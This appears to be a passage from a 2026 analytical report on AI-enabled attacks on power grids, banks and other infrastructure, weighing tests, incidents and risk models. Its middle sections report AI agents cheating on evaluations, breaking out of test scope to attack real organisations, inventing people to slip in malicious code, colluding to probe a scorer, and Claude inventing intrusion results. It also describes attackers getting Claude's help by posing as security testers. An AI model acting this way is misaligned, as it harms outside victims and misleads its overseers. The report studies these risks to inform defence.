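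The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up work on a known attack, but weaker evidence that it could devise one, because the description already contained the hardest decisions. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the laboratory hopes to eventually release ALOHA publicly. Small utilities could then use it to test themselves cheaply, but attackers could also download it.

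The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a more general testbed for AI agents in power systems and other operational technology. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to use it. Testers can change one part of the set-up, such as the tools or the instructions, and measure the effect, or they can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

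Both methods address weaknesses in the other tests. CritBench showed that tools alone can nearly double a score on live tasks, so a single result with one set of tools is hard to interpret. A test that gets harder as models improve should also take longer to become obsolete than one with a fixed number of steps. Stormbreaker is promising but unproven, because the July announcement gave no results for any model.

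### From a successful test to a blackout

Each of these experiments covers a small part of what a regional blackout requires:

| Link in the attack | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the office to the plant | AISI: 3 of 10 attempts. Booz Allen: one laboratory | A well-separated network with people watching it |
| Taking control of unfamiliar equipment | Zhou and colleagues: 137 of 240 runs | Controllers that restrict who can change them |
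| Making the effect last | Zhou and colleagues: 75 of those 137 runs | Anything longer than 30 seconds, and any human response |
| Opening breakers | Keppler and colleagues: simulated device | Real breakers, relays and current |
| Choosing sites whose loss would start a cascade | None | The whole link |
| Acting at dozens or hundreds of sites together | None | The whole link |
| Defeating the recovery | None | The whole link |

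Multiplying the success rates in the table would not give a meaningful estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because the rates come from different models on different equipment and three links have no rate. Those three include coordination, which van der Merwe considers the main difficulty in a $100 billion attack, and recovery, where premise 2 is weakest.

PLCBench requires a model to hold a tank at the wrong level for 30 seconds, which is a control problem. A week-long regional blackout would last about 20,000 times as long, and the main difficulty would be overcoming engineers who can drive to a substation and operate it by hand.

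Results from one PLC don't simply scale up to many sites either. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs on one PLC and in 6 of 12 on another. If 100 sites all used the same PLC, an attacker might succeed at nearly all of them or at about half, depending on which PLC it was. A mix of PLCs would make the outcome more predictable, but the attacker would have to learn several systems.

Testers could fill much of this gap without using a real grid. They could connect dozens of controllers of different types to a simulation of a regional grid, let a model attack it, and have experienced operators try to restore power. The score should be customer-hours without electricity, the unit used for real outages. A model that opened 50 breakers would score close to zero if the operators closed them again within minutes.

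## Judging whether models would attack without instruction

In all the tests described so far, a person chose the goal, so the results don't show whether a model would attack without being told to. A model that is able to attack won't necessarily do so on its own.

Assessors have to judge a model's intentions indirectly, from how often it goes beyond its assigned scope, under what conditions, and for what apparent purpose. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on all three.

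### How often models leave their assigned scope

The mildest cases are cheating on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Every model AISI checked cheated at times, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more often. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), more often than the newer GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%). AISI thinks training techniques explain much of the variation. Many of these shortcuts hurt nobody, but when a set-up error made a task impossible, one model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from outside and triggered a security alert.

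Models went further in July, when some acted against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise on seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

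Several actions can come from one run, so it is more useful to count runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. They weren't, because one agent left accounts and files on a public website that later agents found and used. The absence of incidents among the other five models is not very reassuring, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of getting through nine without an incident.

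Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own tests, and it later found a fourth incident, from January. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but containment had failed and they did have access. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching the transcripts (full records) of about 141,000 runs. That is about one run in 23,500, far below the 21% for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise. The two rates are hard to compare because a useful rate counts only runs in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave, and few of the 141,000 may have combined a very hard task with a working internet connection.

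The largest incident also began as a test, in July, when containment failed while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Contact with other agents made a large difference, so testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a group would do.

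In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. There are too many incidents to dismiss as one company's mistake, but calculating a rate would require the total number of runs.

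### Why a good score on one test is weak reassurance

OpenAI and AISI have each tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and they got opposite results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: left its scope on a hard or impossible task | Not stated | 48.2% | 0.0% |

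AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so part of the explanation may be that Sol sometimes tried and failed. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face attack, as noze describes, and another possible explanation is that it trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure without removing the tendency behind it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable outside findings, although its more detailed safety document included some.

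AISI's test conditions probably raised the attack rate. The misuse filters were off, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something unusual. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and it sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval. A person might have done the same. More worryingly, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

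### Harm as a by-product and harm as a goal

A model may cause harm as a by-product of pursuing its task, or harm may be its goal. The harm in the 2026 incidents looks much more like a by-product.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An estimated 30–40% of the targets in the test were impossible to attack in the required way, and agents given these targets were looking for ways to trick the scorer into passing them. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, which fits this account because the attack had by then yielded little that would help fool the scorer. However, many runs also ended around then, which may explain some of the drop.

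Still, some of these agents risked failing their own tasks, and so lowering their own scores, to gather information for the group. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped the group. The investigation also had serious limits. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack.

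Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Mythos 5, for example, tried to use credentials for online payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a phone number and register an email address. It needed the address to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems then installed.

A model's own explanation is weak evidence of its motive. Anthropic first reported, based on its models' written reasoning, that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and added clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company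 and assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus incident, but probably not the Mythos one.

Experiments like these could also help show whether harm is a by-product of a model's task or its goal. A tester could give the model the answer to its task halfway through an attack and see whether it stops. If it continues with nothing left to gain, harm may be its goal. AISI's July runs were a partial version of this test. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise was impossible without leaving its scope, but agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The apparent impossibility of the task was therefore not the only cause, though these agents were still trying to solve the exercise.

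### What this means for a grid or a bank

A model that damaged a grid while pursuing another goal would probably cause a short, local outage. It might disable a controller while looking for data, as Forescout's researchers accidentally ruined a device. But it would have no reason to choose the sites most likely to start a cascade, keep hidden access to a hundred others or obstruct repair crews. A $100 billion blackout depends on that kind of sustained effort. The main exception would be if repairs interrupted the model's task, because a persistent agent might then treat the crews as an obstacle.

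Banks are more exposed than electric grids to harm that an agent causes while pursuing another goal, because money is useful for many tasks. Most tasks need only small amounts, but an agent told to earn as much as possible has no obvious stopping point. An agent could also accidentally disable a technology supplier that many banks share, which would strain the banking system. Recovery would be easier than after a deliberate attack, since the agent would have little reason to corrupt the backups.

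These limits would not apply to a model whose goal was harm. A model that wanted a long blackout or a banking crisis would have reasons to choose its targets carefully, wait for a vulnerable moment and obstruct the recovery. It would also have a reason to behave well during tests, so a low rate of misbehaviour in them would be less reassuring. None of the incidents described here shows a model with such a goal.

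Some later reports do involve finance. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted AI agents were accessing accounts at large American banks. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) says this typically happens after customers give an AI assistant their login details, and that some agents have reportedly acted outside their instructions. The banks find it hard to tell these agents from ones following instructions, so nobody knows how common the problem is. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in Scripps News' *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, says a "rogue" agent may simply be doing its task in a way its developer didn't expect. These reports matter because they come from ordinary use instead of tests, but misusing a login that a customer supplied is not the same as breaking into a bank.

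Other reports are harder to classify. *US Banks Detect Access By AI Agents Without User Authorisation* mentions October accounts of agents interfering with the Wikimedia Foundation and sending police false homicide tips. In late November, an AI-assisted attack on Britain's benefits ministry kept millions of claimants out of many of its online services for at least five days. The government had not named the attacker by early December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, so the case can't count as an unprompted attack.

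None of the victims identified above is an energy company, but a utility might have had such an incident and not noticed it, or chosen not to disclose it.

### Will unprompted attacks grow with ability?

The best evidence that models would attack without instruction is AISI's simulation, in which each newer OpenAI model completed out-of-scope attacks more often than the one before. The Hugging Face agents also did things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

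There are also strong reasons to blame the tests. Testers told the models to hack something, removed the misuse filters and sometimes set impossible tasks. Instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI notes that AISI's July prompt listed the networks in scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate on a real network could be lower.

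Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how often models attempt attacks with how dangerous each attempt is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models attack something outside their scope in 10% of runs, and that better skills raise the success rate of those attacks from 2% to 40%. Successful attacks would rise from 2 to 40 per 1,000 runs, although the models were no more inclined to attack than before. The evidence that models become more inclined to attack as they improve is mixed, but there is much better evidence that each attempt becomes more dangerous.

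Permissive tests also resemble some real situations. Ordinary users give agents impossible tasks, vague instructions and internet access, though they rarely ask them to hack anything. A criminal running a downloadable model does ask it to hack, and can run it without filters. An attack that spreads beyond the target its human operator chose therefore seems more likely in the near future than one that begins without a human attacker.

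Better measurements could show how much of the problem comes from the tests:

| Measurement | If the test conditions are to blame | If the tendency grows with ability |
|---|---|---|
| The same exercise with a solvable task and explicit limits | Out-of-scope attacks almost disappear | They continue and become more common in newer models |
| New traps unlike any past incident | Newer models do no worse than older ones | Newer models do worse |
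| Incidents per million tasks in ordinary use, with filters on | The rate stays low | The rate rises with each generation |

Access to training data would also help investigators check whether developers had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find one. METR wants outside investigators to be able to examine training data and run the models involved.

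These tests would have to be much larger than AISI's 122 runs. To be 95% confident that a model attacks outside its scope in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without an incident. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 attacks a day if companies ran a million such tasks daily.

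## Checking test results against real attacks that used AI

Tests measure what models can do in conditions the tester chose. Their results can be checked against real incidents, in which people used models to attack networks whose owners wanted to keep them out. If the abilities measured in tests give attackers a large advantage, that advantage should eventually show up in incidents.

### How to grade an incident

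Incident reports are harder to interpret than test scores, because nobody observed the whole attack and the organisation describing it often has something to sell. An assessor can ask the same four questions about each case:

1. What did the AI do?
2. What did people do?
3. What is the evidence for both answers?
4. Who reported the case, and what do they gain from the report?

A useful question is whether the attack would have continued if the people involved had stopped participating. If not, the AI provided uplift, no matter how much of the work it did.

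The best evidence of AI use is a record of the model's output, either in the AI company's logs or in files the attacker left behind. An official statement without supporting evidence is weaker, and speed alone is the weakest of the three because ordinary scripts are also fast. For that reason, the Binance theft can't be counted as an AI attack.

A report can be accurate even if the organization behind it has a stake in the findings, but that stake affects which parts deserve the most trust. An AI company benefits if people think its model is powerful, so its admissions that the model failed are more credible than its claims that the model succeeded.

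| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Evidence of AI use | Reporter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, September 2025 | Most of the technical work | Chose targets, approved each escalation, checked results | Strong: the model's logs | Sells the model |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Wrote tools, found a route towards the control systems, tried passwords | Chose the victim and directed the AI | Strong: the attacker's files | Sells industrial security |
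| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Apparently the rest | Moderate: a statement by five US agencies | Wants owners to secure equipment |
| European refrigeration, October and November 2026 | Nothing established | Apparently everything | None | Wants owners to fix basic weaknesses |

### An espionage campaign that relied on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group broke into about 10–20% of its targets.

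The attackers built a system that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and assigned them to copies of Claude. They got Claude to do these jobs by presenting them as part of a legitimate security test. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That percentage depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the person did about 3–4% of the work. But people made the main decisions to escalate, including when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

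An attacker could program the system to approve everything automatically. A bigger obstacle was that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Someone had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most tests count only completed attacks, but testers should also report how often a model wrongly reports success.

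The evidence that Claude did the work is strong, but Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that outsiders could check. The attackers also wanted information rather than disruption, so the case does not show whether Claude could have stopped a bank's payments or damaged a chemical plant.

### A water utility in Monterrey

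Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker targeted nine Mexican government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, analysed more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about the network. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but Claude found a server that connected the office network to the plant's systems and recognised its importance. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None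 worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

This supports premise 2 in one respect, because Claude supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked. Claude identified the server within hours of the attacker's entry, which Dragos says usually takes people much longer. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and kept revising it as parts failed. The techniques were publicly known, so the main gain was speed.

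Ordinary security stopped the attack at the boundary between IT and OT, but a single password is weak protection. If the password had been easier to guess, the attacker would have reached a platform for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. The attacker would then have had to keep a harmful effect going, which was also an obstacle in many of the PLCBench runs.

Dragos concludes that current models do not provide new abilities specific to industrial systems, and says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. These findings carry weight because a company that sells protection has little reason to play down the threat. Dragos also advises that prevention alone is becoming less effective. That may be right, but it deserves more scrutiny because Dragos sells monitoring and prevention worked in this case.

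### Scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts against these industrial controllers. The scripts pose as ordinary monitoring tools and can read or change a controller's data. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet with old software or weak protection. Energy was among the most targeted industries.

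The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the same type of device played a key role in attacks already under way on American water systems. Hackers affected water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. This may be the closest any public case comes to AI-assisted physical disruption, but neither account shows that an AI-written script caused the pressure changes.

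The agencies did not identify the attackers, as CyberInsider noted, and they do not explain in their technical account how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have secret evidence, or they may have judged from the style of the code, which would be much less convincing. They also write that AI has "dramatically" reduced the time and expertise needed, but they give no measurement. Experts told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. A large reduction is therefore plausible, but measuring it would require knowing how long similar attackers took without AI.

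### Warm freezers across Europe

On the night of October 11, 2026, hackers began changing the settings of refrigeration controllers in French shops. According to Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii*, French officials found that the attacks affected about 700 sites, caused at least 15 fires, and spoiled tens of millions of euros' worth of food. French investigators also linked the campaign to attacks on equipment at small hydroelectric plants. A second wave hit supermarkets in other European countries in early November.

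Nobody has established that the people who hacked European supermarket fridges used AI. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) quotes Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "this wasn't an AI attack". That is slightly too firm, because attackers can use AI to write a script without leaving any sign of it on the victim's systems. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* noted that investigators had not publicly established the exact method. But the head of the centre said that the French fridges were directly connected to the internet and had default passwords. The attack did not require AI, so any help AI gave was probably small.

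Attackers' own claims are weak evidence, because hackers who want attention could exaggerate their use of AI as easily as their responsibility for an attack. *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reported on November 4 that two pro-Russian groups had claimed the supermarket fridge attacks. By November 10, France had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was seeking arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). Iran denies involvement, and *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported later that month that nobody had yet blamed a group for the second wave.

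The freezer attacks show that the number of sites is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. Van der Merwe considers coordination across dozens to hundreds of sites the main difficulty in a $100 billion grid attack, yet the freezer hackers caused physical effects at about 700 sites with no known help from AI. They could do so because the sites used a few types of controller with similar weaknesses and changing the settings at each one was enough. They did not have to cross from an office network to a plant, work out which sites mattered most or stop anyone from repairing the damage. At one butcher's shop in Athens, a technician regained control in two hours.

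### The dispute over what these cases show

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He argues that political institutions move far more slowly. If he is right about how fast AI is improving, the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of what attackers will be able to do a year later.

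Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, agrees with Amodei's warning that people will die, but for different reasons. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports his view that the danger comes from combining AI tools with poorly protected infrastructure. He thinks scenarios in which AI acts completely alone can distract from attacks that are already happening. Other experts in the Financial Times analysis, which the Romanian article summarizes, also worry more about AI strengthening human attackers than about an AI taking over the internet by itself.

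Lee suggests that Russian groups could use AI to analyse what they learned from attacking Ukraine's grid and then launch larger attacks. He also points to a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which might have caused a major accident if the malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. AI could make such mistakes less common. But Russian hackers failed to cause a larger blackout than their 2015 one despite years of practice, so something besides a lack of analysis probably held them back.

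The best numbers in the dispute come from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which counted about 1,500 cyber extortion incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. None of the cases its researchers analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

Comparing these figures with the earlier trend gives a rough estimate of how much AI has increased the number of attacks. Incidents grew by an average of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, 2026 would have about 9,700, while the actual pace implies 10,000, about 3% more. This shows no sign of a sudden surge, though AI may have contributed to the earlier growth, and the count does not measure how much harm each attack did. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025, so more groups, rather than more attacks by each group, account for much of the increase.

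The absence of fully AI-run cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If the researchers had examined 300 randomly chosen incidents closely enough to recognise such an attack and found none, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 attacks a year. Such attacks are also difficult to recognise. Orange Cyberdefense investigates victims, who see the intruder's actions but not who or what chose them, while Anthropic sees how people use Claude but not what they do with other tools. And extortion cases do not include unprompted attacks such as the one on Hugging Face.

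Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a position between Amodei's and Lee's. His reasonable worst case is an AI-assisted attack that spreads by accident, like a faster version of WannaCry or NotPetya, the malware that spread worldwide in 2017. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage without modern AI. Martin thinks such an attack would probably not be fully automated. People could start it and then lose control of it, so asking only whether an attack was fully autonomous would miss an important danger.

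Amodei and Lee could both be right, because Lee describes attacks up to 2026 and Amodei describes where AI is heading. They disagree mainly about whether better models will soon make human attackers unnecessary. The incidents cannot settle that question, but they can help explain why attacks have not yet become more damaging even though models score highly on tests.

### Why tests and incidents differ

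GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network in every run. In the real attack in Monterrey, Claude could not get past a password. The Monterrey attacker used older models, but that does not explain why attackers have not done more with better ones.

One answer is that attackers don't need to. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, told the Financial Times that criminals won't spend money on zero-days when they can get in with phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). In Mexico, the attacker used GPT-4.1, which was already dated. The refrigeration hackers apparently needed only exposed equipment and known weaknesses. This explanation fits criminals better than powerful states. Hutchins believes those states are saving their best tools, in which case outsiders would not have seen them.

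Attackers may also lack access to the best models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's public models refuse many requests for help with hacking. These limits give defenders only a little time, because AISI found that downloadable models lag the best models by four to seven months. At that pace, downloadable models should match Mythos Preview by about November 2026 and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

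Real defences also partly explain the gap between test results and real attacks. Most of the tests gave the model access to the network and had no defenders, whereas GTG-1002 faced real defences and failed against most of its targets. But defences can't explain the whole gap, because many small utilities and shops have weak ones.

Some attacks remain hidden because companies may not report an intrusion, or investigators may not notice that AI helped with it. This helps explain why there are few known AI attacks, since AI's role in hundreds of thefts could go unreported. It doesn't explain why there has been no catastrophic attack, because nobody could hide a regional blackout.

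Finally, attackers need time to build tools around a new model, and investigators need time to publish. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and reported it in mid-November. The Monterrey intrusion began in January 2026, and Gambit Security published its findings on the wider campaign in April. Reports that appear in early 2027 will mostly describe attacks from 2026, some of which used models that will be out of date by then.

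These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Main explanation | What should happen in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Attackers don't need the best models | Attacks increase but still rely on stolen passwords and known flaws, except where defenders have closed the easy routes |
| Attackers lack access | Advanced attacks increase sharply within months of downloadable models matching GPT-6 Astra |
| Defences work | Failed attempts rise much faster than successes, which are mostly against poorly protected organisations |
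| Attacks go unreported | Investigators who recover attackers' files find AI in many cases that first looked ordinary |
| Attackers and investigators need time | Reported attacks become steadily more autonomous, several months behind the test scores |

The first explanation has the most support so far, because attackers used known weaknesses and publicly available tools in all four cases. If it is right, there will probably be more attacks of familiar kinds in 2027, with AI doing more of the work. Limited access is the easiest explanation to test. If downloadable models match GPT-6 Astra by April and reports published by the end of the year show no increase in advanced attacks, limited access was probably not what held attackers back. A sharp increase would mean the tests had given several months' warning.

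## Estimating probability and loss

Governments, insurers and AI companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing large attacks before anyone knows why these attacks have been so rare. To decide sensibly, they need an estimate of how often large attacks would happen and how much each would cost.

### The basic model

The simplest estimate multiplies three factors:

expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

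Suppose attackers make one serious attempt at a $100 billion blackout every five years, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year. AI can change all three factors. If it doubled the number of attempts, tripled the chance of success and made each blackout 50% more costly by hindering the recovery, the expected loss would rise ninefold to $1.8 billion a year. Errors also multiply, so if each factor could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

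An expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how large the loss in a single year could be. In the first example, the country loses nothing in most years and $100 billion about once every 500 years. Ordinary fraud that costs $200 million every year has the same expected loss but is much easier to cope with. An assessor should therefore also give the chance that losses in a year exceed certain amounts, such as $10 billion and $100 billion.

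### How SaferAI gets its numbers

The most detailed public attempt to apply this model to AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the nonprofit SaferAI. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

SaferAI splits each attack into steps and estimates the chance of success at each one, given that the attacker has completed the step before. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. These are the most likely values without AI:

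| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the attackers' code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% |
| Taking the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |

Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance of completing the attack. SaferAI's most likely values are 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, which implies 2,000 attempts and about 128 successes a year. If 30% of victims pay, as SaferAI estimates, the groups collect about 38 ransoms.

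SaferAI calls the increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift":

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

If AI raised the chance of success at each of the three weakest steps in the table to 80% (an invented figure), the chance of completing the attack would rise to 16.8%, an efficacy uplift of 2.6.

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI affects each factor, and nine agreed. They considered only the ransomware scenario. For each factor at each of five levels of AI skill, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. SaferAI defined each level by the hardest task a model could solve on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates.

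SaferAI combines the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each run uses only one expert's values because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

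Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler, but it would usually give too low an answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

SaferAI's range for the number of ransomware groups runs from 1 to 40, with 10 the most likely. If the ends of that range are treated as firm limits, the average is 13.5. The same calculation for attempts, which range from 75 to 500, gives an average of 229, compared with a most likely value of 200. Using the averages instead of the most likely values raises the expected number of attacks from 2,000 to about 3,100. Multiplying the lowest values for every step gives a 0.1% chance of completing the attack, and multiplying the highest gives 43%, but neither combination is likely.

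### What SaferAI found

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks increased it further. With the AI of 2025, the expected loss from amateur phishing rose most, because models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, so an assessor who measures only the chance of success would miss much of AI's effect.

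The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this was partly an artifact of the method. Human experts were too scarce to cover every scenario, so for eight of them SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. These simulated experts sometimes gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than SaferAI had used for attacks without AI. For example, if a range of between 1 and 40 groups became between 5 and 15, the average would fall from 13.5 to 10, even though the most likely number was still 10.

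On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

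SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It leaves out how defenders would respond and assumes that attackers can use AI without restrictions, both of which bias its estimates upward. It doesn't model extreme losses separately, which probably biases them downward. The AI models it treated as the best available are more than a year old, so its estimates for the higher level of AI skill are probably the better guide to late 2026.

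Splitting an attack into steps may not improve the estimate. A forum post about SaferAI's method, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, notes that a standard textbook cites three studies in which detailed questions produced better estimates than one overall question. But those studies are decades old, and combining many small estimates could cancel out the benefit. The steps are still useful because they show where experts disagree. If two experts' totals differ by a factor of ten, they can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or how well a company can defend itself.

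*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian networks, the type of model SaferAI uses, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Experiments could replace some of the guesses in these networks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. But trials like this are expensive, can't test future AI models, and can't realistically reproduce a state's best hackers attacking a defence company.

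### An attack on fifty sites

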